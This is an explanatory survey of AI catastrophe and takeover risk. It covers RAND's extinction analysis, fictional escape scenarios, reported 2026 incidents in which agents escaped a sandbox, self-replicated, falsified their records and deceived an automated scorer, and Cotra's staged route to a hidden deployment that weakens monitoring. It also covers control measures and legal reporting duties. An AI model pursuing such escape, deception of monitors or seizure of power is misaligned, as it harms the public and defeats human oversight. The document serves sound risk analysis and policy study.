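| The objective of causing extinction | Motive | Any goal that leads agents to do damage, even as a side effect |
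| Control of key physical systems | Access, and a route to broad harm | Access to computers that essential services already depend on |
| The ability to survive and operate without people to maintain it | Persistence | Enough running time to do the damage, perhaps an hour |
| The ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection | Weak oversight, and access gained through people | A delay before anyone reacts |

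RAND's requirements match the six conditions only loosely in places. Persistence, among the six, means surviving people's attempts to shut the agents down, whereas RAND requires the AI to keep running without people. A model copied to a hundred rented servers might be very hard to shut down but still stop within days if nobody ran the power grid. RAND also has no requirement that corresponds to the condition on numbers. It treats the AI as a single actor, although an attacker that had to reach every isolated community would presumably need to be in many places at once.

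An AI could also meet the first requirement, the objective of causing extinction, without valuing extinction for its own sake. It might want something else and conclude that people would always stand in the way. That would still require far more ambition than the agents showed in any of the summer's incidents.

### What falls away when the harm is smaller

Vermeer stresses that none of the extinction scenarios could happen by accident. Smaller disasters, however, can be accidental. The CrowdStrike update had no objective, and each program in the flash crash was working as intended. A fleet of agents could do great harm unintentionally if they shared a flaw or damaged systems while trying to finish a task.

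Control of physical systems also becomes less important. WannaCry, for example, disrupted hospitals by locking ordinary computers. Agents may not need to deceive anyone if the damage takes an hour. They also wouldn't need to survive without human maintainers, because a disaster that kills thousands would still leave engineers running the power stations that the agents rely on.

The threshold for extinction is far higher than the threshold for a disaster. A pandemic that killed one person in a million worldwide would cause about 8,000 deaths. Even killing 99.9999% of people might not cause extinction, because by Vermeer's reckoning the roughly 8,000 survivors might be enough to save the species if they could find each other. Almost every obstacle that RAND describes concerns the last few survivors. An attacker who wanted to kill only thousands of people would not have to reach isolated communities,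 but would still have to do the physical work of making a weapon.

RAND's conclusion about nuclear weapons also offers little reassurance about disasters short of extinction. One warhead exploding over a city could kill far more people than most definitions of a disaster require. According to *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, the full study rates two of its three nuclear scenarios as serious risks: deceiving the people who can order a launch, and taking control of the weapons without authorisation. RAND's conclusion about the heating route is more reassuring, because making even a tenth of the gas needed for extinction would take a vast industry.

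A long loss of essential services is harder to cause than a short one. To keep services down for months, agents would need either the persistence to return after each repair or enough control of physical systems to destroy equipment that takes months to replace. Agents that caused a long blackout might also cut off their own computing power, unless they were running somewhere that still had electricity.

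RAND does take such disasters seriously. After a 2022 act of Congress, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) assessed threats to human civilisation as well as to the survival of the species, including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which participants played senior American security officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue agents. Vermeer took part in that work and later wrote *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, about last-resort responses to an AI that has spread around the world.

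Some sceptics of extinction also think the smaller harms deserve more attention. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, breaks risk into three factors:

**risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability**

Hazard is the probability of a harmful event, exposure is the value of what could be lost, and vulnerability is how badly the event would damage it. If the exposure is every future human life, the risk looks enormous even when the hazard is tiny and vaguely defined. Benthall objects that "AI" is too imprecise a name for a hazard, and considers more mundane losses far more likely. Vulnerability to those losses is also easier to study, for example by counting how many hospitals had their systems crash in one night.

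### Does RAND underrate more capable AI?

The Existential Risk Observatory first objects that RAND gives no reason why an advanced AI would confine itself to three routes. To rule out the rest, RAND's team would have had to predict the plans of something much more intelligent than they are. A commenter on the reply asked for an example of another method, since even a very intelligent AI would have a limited set of tools. The answer discussed gaining control over people but did not name a new physical route. It is reasonable to expect a superhuman AI to think of something people have missed, but this doesn't establish how likely it would be to succeed.

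The second, stronger objection is that those who seize power rarely kill everyone first. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the population. An AI that gained control in a similar way could have people build the robots that would later replace them, without having to rush to finish before the power failed. Most of RAND's obstacles apply to an AI that tries to kill everyone while people are still free to resist.

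One weakness of the comparison is that the German army was already in the Netherlands and could occupy what it had defeated. Agents that shut down a country's banks and hospitals would frighten its people without being able to govern them. The objection therefore changes the question from how an AI could kill everyone to how it could take and hold power, which is the question most written takeover scenarios start with.

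The Observatory also doubts that an AI would have to wait for capable robots. The AI could steal money from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hire people to do the physical work. The workers wouldn't need to know what they were working on, but any of them could become a witness. Hiring people would therefore make RAND's second requirement easier to meet and the fourth harder.

### Evidence since the study

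The evidence has changed most on the persuasion requirement. In the British tests, Mythos 5 tried to deceive people without being told to, but it failed to deceive one alert student, a much easier task than deceiving every regulator in the world for years. METR found in the spring that agents were poor at strategy and stealth, though models have improved quickly since then.

*How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* (Lee, 2026) reports that a hacker group used swarms of AI agents against about 50 organisations, including operators of critical infrastructure. In a month, the agents found more than a dozen previously unknown flaws in network equipment. This is clear progress towards the connections to physical systems that RAND had in mind. However, people directed the attacks, and an intruder on a utility's network does not necessarily control its machinery.

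The evidence on biological weapons also concerns misuse. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic identified five cases in which people used Claude for their own purposes in ways that might support the development of such weapons, according to 凤凰网. Lee cites RAND's 2025 conclusion that turning an AI's instructions into a working weapon still takes expertise and laboratory skill. Helpers with both would reduce that obstacle for an AI, but it would first have to recruit or deceive them.

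Human use of biological weapons is also the only way the *Lancet* commission expects AI might cause extinction. The commission estimated that malicious use of AI could cause the loss of about 10.4 billion years of healthy life by 2100, compared with 9.35 billion for nuclear conflict. The gap is small, and the nuclear figure corresponds to about 133 million deaths, less than 2% of humanity, so neither number measures the chance of extinction. The estimates therefore give less reason for alarm than the headline of 凤凰网's article, which says AI is more likely than nuclear weapons to destroy humanity.

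The other two requirements look much as they did in 2025. Agents can now copy a model from one poorly defended machine to another, but people still supply electricity and replace broken parts. None of the agents in the summer's incidents showed any sign of having a goal of killing people.

Vermeer opposes halting AI development, because people value its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. The Observatory considers waiting irresponsible. RAND's physical analysis cannot settle that dispute, which is partly about how much risk those benefits justify. Vermeer also recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance. Those measures would obstruct a human attacker as well as an AI, but they would not help a hospital whose computers had all failed at once.

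## Scenarios of takeover by escaped agents, and their critics

RAND's critics pointed out that an AI might seize power first and deal with the survivors later. Several writers have tried to describe how that could happen in fictional scenarios. These put the necessary steps in order, so readers can compare some of the steps with what real agents have done. Because the scenarios are fiction, they can't show that a takeover is likely.

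### Five stories of escape

*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, as it builds increasingly capable AI systems. In one of its two endings, OpenBrain plans to shut down a system called Agent-4 and replace it with a safer version. In a variation, the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, Agent-4 discovers the plan and escapes. The timeline's author compared four other stories about escaped AI while planning it.

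| Scenario | How the AI leaves control | How it gains resources and survives | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years* | U3 gives itself to spies and slips out through an insecure cloud server. | Nobody notices the escape, and copies still inside the company keep improving. | U3 releases engineered diseases in 30 cities, then offers survivors vaccines if they surrender. |
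| *Scale Was All We Needed, At First* | ALICE escapes from Google DeepMind, which announces the fact. | It runs scams, makes threats and manipulates people into helping. | It attacks infrastructure, people riot, and it sends demands to the US president. |
| *It Looks Like You're Trying to Take Over the World* | Clippy gets onto the internet unnoticed. | It funds itself with a cryptocurrency scheme and hijacks a billion devices through a flaw in Linux. | It trains a better version of itself and wipes out humanity within a month. |
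| *AI and Leviathan* | Several weaker AIs leak onto the internet. | They infect computers as adaptive malware. | The internet splits up, and governments take over computing and telecommunications. |
| *Rogue Replication Timeline* | Weak agents copy themselves from mid-2026, and Agent-4 escapes in October 2027. | Agent-4 lies low and works on a successor outside the company. | The author's early plan left this open. |

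Some of the dates in these scenarios have already passed. U3 releases its diseases in June 2026, and the *Rogue Replication Timeline* has agents copying themselves freely from the middle of that year. Nobody has reported either event. Missed dates cast more doubt on a scenario's timing than on its sequence of events, but they are a reason not to treat the remaining dates as forecasts.

### Which steps have evidence behind them

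Some evidence supports the escape itself. OpenAI's agents got out of their sandbox in July, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that their weights stayed on OpenAI's computers. In laboratory tests, agents told to spread have copied small open-weight models from one machine to another. Nobody has reported an agent taking a leading company's secret weights. Open-weight models don't have to escape, so the leaks in *AI and Leviathan* require much less than the escape of Agent-4.

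Making money is one of the weakest steps in these scenarios. Opus 4.7 earned nothing in METR's money-making test, and Mythos 5 could not raise enough money to buy a phone number. Clippy, by contrast, runs a cryptocurrency scheme that gets past customer identity checks. An agent that steals computing power needs less money, and the July agents did take over someone else's application running at a cloud company.

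The Clippy scenario assumes that an AI could train a better version of itself on a billion hijacked devices. If each had as much computing power as the average hijacked device in the Kimwolf network, together they would match about 20,000 H100 chips, and phones and office computers would add more. But the chips that train a large model have to exchange data constantly, and home internet connections are far slower than the links inside a data centre.

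One of Anthropic's incidents stayed hidden for about seven months, which is good evidence that misbehaving agents can go unnoticed for a while. But there is no evidence that they could survive a determined search, as U3 and Clippy do. The harm at the end of the stories is also mostly assumed. U3 and Clippy both rely on advanced robots, and U3 also tricks scientists into running its experiments. RAND's study found this kind of physical work to be a serious obstacle.

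The stories differ most over whether an AI can keep getting smarter. U3 improves because copies of it can still use a company's data centres, while Clippy improves on stolen hardware. In *AI and Leviathan*, shortages of data and computing power hold back even the companies, and rogue agents remain one problem among many.

### A takeover or a permanent nuisance

In an open takeover, the AI reveals itself and people submit. It has to be able to hurt people badly enough to make them obey, and to keep doing so while they fight back. In the more modest scenarios of *AI and Leviathan* and the first year of the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, people can't get rid of a population of rogue agents, but the agents do limited damage.

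Such a population would need to be large and persistent, but it would not need robots, weapons or a plan. It would be a loss of control, but not necessarily a disaster. Ordinary malware already persists this way on badly maintained devices. Agents that survived by fraud would add to existing cybercrime, which Sourbut considers largely manageable.

People's reaction could do more harm than the agents themselves. In *AI and Leviathan*, open websites start restricting access to keep bots out, and online discussion moves to private channels. In Clippy's story, governments try to lock down the internet, but only law-abiding companies comply. The lockdown causes a global recession and misses most of Clippy's networks. WannaCry had a milder version of this effect, since most of the hospital trusts it disrupted reported no infection.

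Whether the damage would stay limited is less clear. Each time defenders removed the copies they could find, the best-hidden ones would remain. An agent that can install one model can also install a newer one, so the whole population might improve whenever somebody published a better open-weight model that ran on the same hardware, though defenders would get that model too. On present evidence, escaped agents could become a lasting nuisance much more easily than they could take over, but their persistence would give later, more capable agents a starting point.

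### Amodei's warning about the internet

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put such scenarios in the news on 12 September 2026. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) reports that he thought a large group of agents could be able to seize control of the internet within six to twelve months if companies did not spend longer on safeguards. That period runs from March to September 2027, so it is too early to say whether he was right.

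For Ortutay (2026), *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, the Associated Press asked other researchers about the idea. According to the article, a takeover of the internet could mean attacks on power grids, water, transport and banks. Amodei himself described less damage, saying that a botnet, a network of machines controlled by malware, could cause billions of dollars in damage. That would pass the threshold in California's law, but NotPetya caused damage on that scale in 2017 without anyone taking over the internet.

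Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, told Ortutay that an agent might escape by contacting a company that rents out computing power and arranging to run there. Nobody could then turn it off, because it would be paying its own bills or the people paying would not know it was there. It could go on to hack more hardware or find money, for example in Bitcoin.

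John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, thinks a takeover is unlikely any time soon. He said the fear would be more realistic if there were evidence that models could replicate themselves on other systems, but called the idea "completely unrealistic" because the smartest models need huge data centres. Palisade Research had published such evidence for small models four months earlier. His point about hardware is a good one for the largest models, and it also applies to Aguirre's route. A model that needs 60 H100s would cost about $2,900 a day to run, assuming a rent of $2 per chip per hour. An agent that can't pay for a phone number is far from being able to afford that, but one that has emptied a company's bank account could.

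Two other people Ortutay quotes object to the premise. Vishal Misra, a computing professor at Columbia University, said that the summer's agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and that the sandboxes were extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, called the Hugging Face attack an example of negligence. Both descriptions fit the July attack well, but they are less reassuring about the future than they may sound, because a takeover could also begin with negligence and bad training.

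Aguirre conceded that an AI system might have no clear motive to hack a hospital. He found it easier to imagine an adversary using AI against critical infrastructure for money or political ends, which would be misuse.

### What Cotra meant by "more than 50% of the way"

Cotra, one of the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack, published a personal essay about it in late August. She wrote that the attack felt like "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", on a path where agents first take over the AI company. Clark (2026) called the essay excellent in *Import AI 471* and quoted the remark, which then spread widely.

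The figure is a distance, not a probability. Cotra compared the attack with the reward hacks known six months earlier, in which a single agent might edit a test or look up an answer, and considered how far agents had moved since then in number, cooperation, deceptiveness and the ambition of their goals. If they had covered more than half the distance, another jump of the same size would take them the rest of the way. She thought such a jump could give agents a strong motive to keep a secret deployment running inside an AI company.

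In response to questions, Cotra expanded the essay on 30 August. She expected leading agents to be capable of setting up a lasting, hidden deployment within about six months, which means by the end of February 2027. Takeover would come later, through a series of further steps:

1. Agents set up a hidden deployment inside an AI company.
2. They weaken the security and monitoring that might expose it.
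3. The company trains more capable models, and the agents draw these into the group.
4. Staff hand over more and more work, until the agents control how the company builds its next models.
5. Governments and armed forces come to depend on those models, which gives the agents a way to seize power by force.

This route avoids the weakest steps in the escape stories, because the company supplies everything and the agents never have to smuggle out weights, earn money or find computing power. The early steps also have rough precedents. OpenAI's agents recruited hundreds of others within hours, and agents running on a different model later used the keys the first group had left behind. The last two steps depend on what people do. A company would have to hand its research over to the agents without any check they couldn't corrupt, and governments would have to rely on the result.

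One reader asked Cotra how a takeover would happen and listed superhuman persuasion, a robot uprising and biological or nuclear threats, most of which seemed out of reach within six months. In her clarification, Cotra puts the seizure of power later but says little about what form it would take. Another reader suspected that "rogue agency" was the wrong idea, and that the agents had simply tried very hard to complete their task and found that hiding information helped.

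Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* objects that "1,200 agents" wrongly suggests 1,200 independently operated AI systems. OpenAI had given the models "a task with no answer, and no way to quit". The point about numbers is correct, since nearly all the agents involved in the attack ran on one model. But if one model has a bad tendency, a company that starts 1,200 copies of it has 1,200 agents with that tendency.

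The 50% figure also averages over changes of very different sizes. The jump from one agent to about 700 was enormous in numbers and cooperation but much smaller in ambition, because the agents still wanted only to pass a test. If a takeover requires agents to want power for longer than a test lasts, adding more agents with the same goal doesn't bring it closer. Cotra would presumably reply that the projects outlived the agents that began them, which is already a step towards longer-term goals.

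Cotra also claimed that the attack might be the last clear warning. The agents had directed their deception at an automated scorer, and she thought they could easily have hidden from human investigators if they had tried. The agents' attempts to falsify their records mostly failed, but the newsletter Platformer similarly warned that if later agents succeed, people may not be able to reconstruct what happened.

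### AI as normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the most developed case against takeover scenarios in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word does not mean trivial.

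Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument on a distinction between capability and power. They define power as the ability to change one's surroundings, and argue that an AI system gets it only if somebody provides it or leaves it unprotected. They accept that capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely. People who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can stop a very capable system from gaining power, so they try to make sure it has good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would focus instead on keeping it from gaining power.

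Narayanan and Kapoor list many ways to keep AI under control that fall between trusting it completely and having a person approve every action. Companies can give each system only the permissions it needs, audit it, monitor it, make its actions reversible and install circuit breakers that halt it automatically. They can also use simpler AI systems to monitor more capable ones. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI tools will make people more capable too, so AI systems should be compared with people who use AI. They predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading anyone to act against their own interest.

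They also argue that dangerous systems would fail long before anyone gave them important work. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as fast as possible. If it broke traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its makers would shut it down at once and redesign it. A system that only pretended to behave well would be harder to catch, but they regard this as an engineering problem in which developers have the advantage of being able to examine the system's internals.

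Narayanan and Kapoor consider an agent that escapes and copies itself. They propose protecting whatever it might attack, because hospitals and power grids need the same defences against criminals. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that they think the risk may turn out to be zero and that research could help to show whether it is. The risk from one asteroid was speculative in the same sense. Early in 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but the true chance was either zero or one, and more measurements settled which.

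### How the sceptics' case has changed since the incidents

The summer's events challenged the paperclip argument. OpenAI's agents did misbehave early, before anyone had put them in charge of something important, but they did the damage at that stage. The company also didn't immediately shut them down and redesign them. Its staff saw the message board in June and let the test continue, and they restarted hacking tests within three days of the July outage.

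In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede that they paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test models, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. They now consider it plausible that AI will give attackers an advantage over defenders, and they call for urgent action.

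They had already qualified another part of their case in May, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They expect AI to change the economy slowly because organisations take a long time to adopt new tools. But an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI, and so can a rogue agent, which can break into a hospital that has never bought an AI product. Slow adoption therefore limits only the harm that agents do in roles people have given them.

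Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the incidents support their main expectation that trouble will appear gradually. The agents' misconduct became public while the agents were still bad at hiding it and far from causing serious harm, and even the small harm they did provoked a fierce reaction. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and that money spent on better control is likely to do more good than money spent on alignment. They also reject the assumption that a rogue agent is catastrophic in itself, and would rather identify each specific danger and defend against it.

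Cotra and the sceptics therefore agree on most of what happened in July but disagree about what it predicts. If agents always become dangerous before becoming good at hiding, people will get more warnings and can respond to them. If the two abilities arrive together, or hiding comes first, what happened in July may have been unusually easy to detect. METR's spring tests support the sceptics for the models of that time, because the agents were much better at engineering than at stealth, but a single model with the opposite pattern would break the rule.

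oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, replies that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it has no bearing on whether the essay is right. Her disagreement about alignment matters more. She considers technical progress on it urgent, whereas the essay holds that people can keep AI under control without breakthroughs. The 2026 update moves some way towards her, since Kapoor and Narayanan now write that controlling agents is not a solved problem and will require sustained investment as the agents improve.

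### Does a long chain of conditions make disaster unlikely?

Every takeover scenario requires many things to go right for the agents, and multiplying the probabilities makes success look very unlikely. If each of the six conditions for a disaster has a 50% chance of holding, and the conditions are independent, the chance that all six hold is one in 64, or about 1.6%.

That seems far from the view of Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. He puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, according to *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026). Extinction would also require much more than a disaster would. Yet small differences in the inputs can produce a gap this large. Six independent conditions at 68% each would give 10%, and nobody can estimate the probability of something like weak oversight precisely enough to tell 50% from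 68%.

The assumption of independence makes an even larger difference. Suppose there is an even chance that AI capabilities rise sharply. If they do, each condition has a 90% chance of holding, and if they don't, each has a 10% chance. Each condition still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that all six hold together is now:

**0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ ≈ 27%**

The result depends on how strongly the shared cause affects the conditions.

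| Chance of each condition if capabilities rise sharply / if they don't | Overall chance of each condition | Chance that all six hold |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% (independent) | 50% | 1.6% |
| 70% / 30% | 50% | 5.9% |
| 90% / 10% | 50% | 27% |
| 100% / 0% | 50% | 50% |

Multiplying the probabilities is still valid if each one is estimated on the assumption that the earlier conditions hold. For example, the estimated probability that agents persist should differ depending on whether thousands of them are already loose on a company's network or it is an ordinary working day.

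Dependence between the conditions can also lower the result. For example, a large group of agents is easier to notice than a small one. If oversight were weak only 20% of the time when there were many rogue agents, and the other conditions stayed independent at 50% each, the result would fall from 1.6% to about 0.6%. Rising capability also helps defenders, so it doesn't make all six conditions more likely. Both the 27% and the 1.6% are illustrations.

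The number of conditions is partly arbitrary. If each has a 50% chance of being met, ten conditions give a combined probability of 0.1% and three give 12.5%, so a sceptic can lower the estimate by dividing one condition into several. Some disasters also require fewer conditions. Dropping persistence, for example, doubles the estimate from 1.6% to about 3%.

A list of obstacles can also go out of date, because conditions that once seemed fanciful can come true by ordinary means. In *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander recalls people saying that AI would be dangerous only if somebody could "magically" get billions of dollars of computing power. Companies then raised the money in the normal way. However, people remember such cases better than the conditions that never came true.

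In July, OpenAI's agents had both a motive and access, which are two of the six conditions. If those two were certain and each of the other four had a 50% chance, the chance of meeting all six would be about 6%. But the July case doesn't justify treating the two as certain, because the agents' motive was to pass a test, and a disaster requires the same agents to meet all the conditions at the same time.

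Narayanan and Kapoor object to putting any probability on catastrophe from AI. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. Forecasters of an AI takeover have neither similar past events nor a precise model. The objection applies to the low estimate of 1.6% as much as to Hubinger's 10%. The arithmetic is still useful for choosing defences. If rising capability could bring about several conditions at once, it is safest to work on the conditions that a more capable agent can't easily change, such as whether a hospital keeps a backup on a disconnected disk.

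## Detecting and shutting down rogue agents that have spread

A backup on a disconnected disk helps a hospital recover, but it doesn't stop the agents that did the damage. In the summer's incidents, the agents were easy to stop once somebody decided to, because a single organisation was running them. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, stopped all its runs within an hour of an alarm. No single organisation can stop every copy of a model when the copies are on machines that belong to many owners in several countries. Somebody has to find each machine, work out who controls it and persuade or force that person to shut the copy down.

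An incomplete clean-up only delays the spread of rogue agents. Suppose that 10,000 copies are running and the number doubles every three days. If defenders remove 99% of them at once, the remaining 100 will grow back to 10,000 in about 20 days. If they remove 99.9%, this will take about 30 days. To end the outbreak, defenders must find every copy or slow the copying, for example by repairing the flaw that lets the agents in.

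### Who could act

A model's developer can cut off copies that still depend on its servers. Once the weights are on other people's hardware, the developer can only help others respond, for instance by telling them what the agents were trying to do and which passwords they had. The developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw it, since anyone may have kept a copy.

Cloud providers can suspend a customer's account and switch off the machines the customer rents. Providers matter most for large models, which can run in few places other than data centres. But a provider has to know which customer to cut off, and that is hard if an agent pays its own bills or works from somebody else's application, as OpenAI's agents did.

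Network operators can block suspicious traffic or disconnect affected customers. This keeps the copies from spreading and reaching their targets but leaves them running. Disconnecting a household may also cut off its phone line and alarm.

Wiping a machine and reinstalling its software is the most reliable remedy, but it usually requires the owner's help. A hospital has technicians who can do this, but a family with an infected TV box probably doesn't know it is infected and has little reason to care while it still works.

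Governments can order any of these parties to act, but only within their own territory. To shut down a real chain of copies like the one in Palisade Research's experiment, defenders would need help from authorities or hosting companies in four countries.

The governments would also need to agree on what was attacking them. In RAND's exercise on a cyberattack by rogue agents, Smith and colleagues found that attribution, or working out who or what was behind the attack, was key to shaping the international response. In July, Hugging Face could tell that AI agents had attacked it but not whose they were. A government that mistook rogue agents for a foreign military might retaliate against a country whose help it needed.

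### RAND's three last resorts

In November 2025, Vermeer examined what the United States might do if an AI had spread around the world, or was about to, and posed an imminent and catastrophic threat. He looked for technical measures with global reach that the country could carry out alone at short notice. This ruled out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, although he expects these to be a critical part of any wider strategy.

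| Option | Likely effect on the agents | Collateral harm | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions in space | Highly uncertain damage to their computers and power supply | Wrecked power grids and communications, and possibly nuclear war | Buildings shield computers, and global coverage takes a great many explosions |
| Global internet shutdown | Slower copying and coordination, but the copies remain | Disruption of payments, public safety, industry and much else | No single authority controls the internet, and agents might find other routes |
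| Specialised AI that hunts the rogue system | Possible removal of copies, or loss of their computing power | Damage to the computers it enters, and a second AI that might escape control | An AI capable enough to win may be too independent to control |

A nuclear explosion high above the Earth sends out an electromagnetic pulse that induces high voltages in wires on the ground. At its full strength of 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse would produce about 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, which could destroy small components connected to it. Equipment attached to long cables is the most exposed. But a windowless building with metal siding reduces the field inside to a tenth of its strength outside, and Vermeer thinks large computing facilities may be especially well shielded. The pulse could therefore ruin the power grid but leave many of the targeted computers working.

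The pulse from one explosion would also reach at least three-quarters of its full strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Iceland. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. The explosions would look like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might respond in kind. Vermeer concludes that a pulse may not be a viable option, and that cutting power to particular data centres or regions would probably be better wherever people could identify the targets.

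Shutting down the internet would be difficult because its designers built it to survive the loss of many of its parts. If all the largest network operators withdrew the routes they announce to other networks, most of the internet would become unreachable, but most of those companies are probably outside the United States. Vermeer considers it more feasible to switch off the root servers of the system that translates website names into numeric addresses. Of the twelve organisations that run these servers, nine have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. However, stored copies of the records would keep most names working for about a day, and agents can use numeric addresses directly, so losing the names might hinder people more than agents.

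Physical disconnection would be harder for the agents to get around, but the world has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks meet, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and the most important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, though satellites and private links would still carry some. Even a complete shutdown would only confine the copies to the machines they had already reached, and people would then have to organise the work of removing them without the internet.

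Vermeer describes two kinds of specialised AI. "Digital vermin" would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power that a rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would find and delete the rogue AI's copies. Its owners could give it entire data centres, a large advantage over a rogue AI limited to whatever computing power it could hijack. But the hunter might need as much independence as its opponent to win, and people could then lose control of it too.

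Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but he calls them highly speculative. The 2026 experiments with adaptive worms have since made one requirement, spreading through unfamiliar machines, look less speculative. They do not show that such a tool could recognise and remove every copy of a rogue agent, or that its owners could stop the tool afterwards.

The options could be combined, but the order matters. Vermeer suggests sending out the hunting AI first, then shutting down the internet to contain whatever remains, and keeping the pulse as a last resort. If the shutdown came first, a hunting AI that spreads over the internet would be of little use.

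He concludes that the existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, which makes prevention and advance planning more important. His analysis is preliminary and covers only the most extreme case. Local action in several countries might be enough against a smaller outbreak, or one that governments had prepared for together.

### How a drastic response could cause a disaster

The world economy produces a little over $300 billion a day. If we assume an internet shutdown would reduce that by a tenth, the loss would reach $1 billion, the damage threshold in California's law, in under an hour. A week-long shutdown would cost about $210 billion, far more than any computer failure so far. The harm to people is harder to estimate, but hospitals, emergency services and water companies all use the internet, and some of them would have no rehearsed way to work without it.

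Officials would have to compare this cost with a threat they did not fully understand:

**expected harm avoided = chance the threat is real × chance the response works × harm the agents would otherwise do**

Suppose officials think there is an even chance that the threat is real, and an even chance that a week-long shutdown would stop it. The shutdown would then be worth its cost only if the agents could do at least about $840 billion in damage. Agents that could do only a tenth of that would justify only a much smaller response. The pulse would be much harder to justify than the shutdown, because it could destroy transformers and other equipment that takes months to replace, so the blackout could continue long after the agents had gone.

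During the WannaCry attack, some hospitals shut down their own systems as a precaution, which was a mild form of the problem. Their decisions were reasonable given what they knew that afternoon. With earlier and better information, officials can often choose a less disruptive response, such as stopping one company's agents before they spread. Whether officials get that information depends largely on what AI companies are required to report.

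### What American law requires companies to report

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public, according to the research organisation Brookings. The attorney general can impose civil penalties. The required contents of a report, as listed by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), are little more than the date, the nature of the incident and whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models.

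State officials can share these reports with the legislature, the governor and the federal government. Sidley, another law firm, explains that the public cannot get them through California's public records law. Members of the public can submit their own reports, so a victim does not have to wait for the developer to file one. Large developers must also send the state confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models internally, every three months according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*.

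The July attack may not have triggered the duty to report. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined SB 53 along with New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the four kinds of incident in the definition require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth has three requirements:

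- The model deceived its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
- This happened outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour.
- The way it happened shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

In July, Arnold and Llerena thought that the attack arguably met the second requirement, were unsure about the first, and were most doubtful about the third. The evidence published in August strengthens the case for the first, because agents had falsified passages in their own records and tried to fool the scorer. There is also some support for the third, since OpenAI now says that the abilities of current models make loss-of-control incidents possible. But a lawyer could argue that fooling a scorer is different from getting around a company's controls, and that an attack that did little lasting damage is weak evidence about mass casualties.

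Arnold and Llerena object to making a reporting duty depend on whether a model was deceptive or how much risk an incident reveals. A company may not know either until somebody has investigated, so such a duty can't be used to prompt the investigation. They would instead require companies to report events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in fields such as hacking, or that expose a security failure, even if nobody was hurt.

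A wider duty to report might bring officials hundreds of trivial reports and lead companies to look less hard for problems they would have to disclose. Arnold and Llerena suggest keeping most reports short, accepting them at regular intervals and letting companies combine and anonymise some of them. They would also give officials the power to investigate the serious ones.

The reporting deadlines are also too long for containing an incident, though the reports are useful for learning from one. An agent could make many copies of itself in 15 days, and the period starts only when the company discovers the incident. Faster warnings might have helped in July. If OpenAI had told other companies about the break-in its responders found on 5 July, Hugging Face might have had a suspect as soon as it detected the attack. But OpenAI's staff would first have had to recognise that their discovery mattered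 to anyone else.

### The European Commission's inquiries

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission's AI Office investigate suspected breaches of the rules on transparency and risk, and fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. In October, the office sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented these requests as the first test of the rules.

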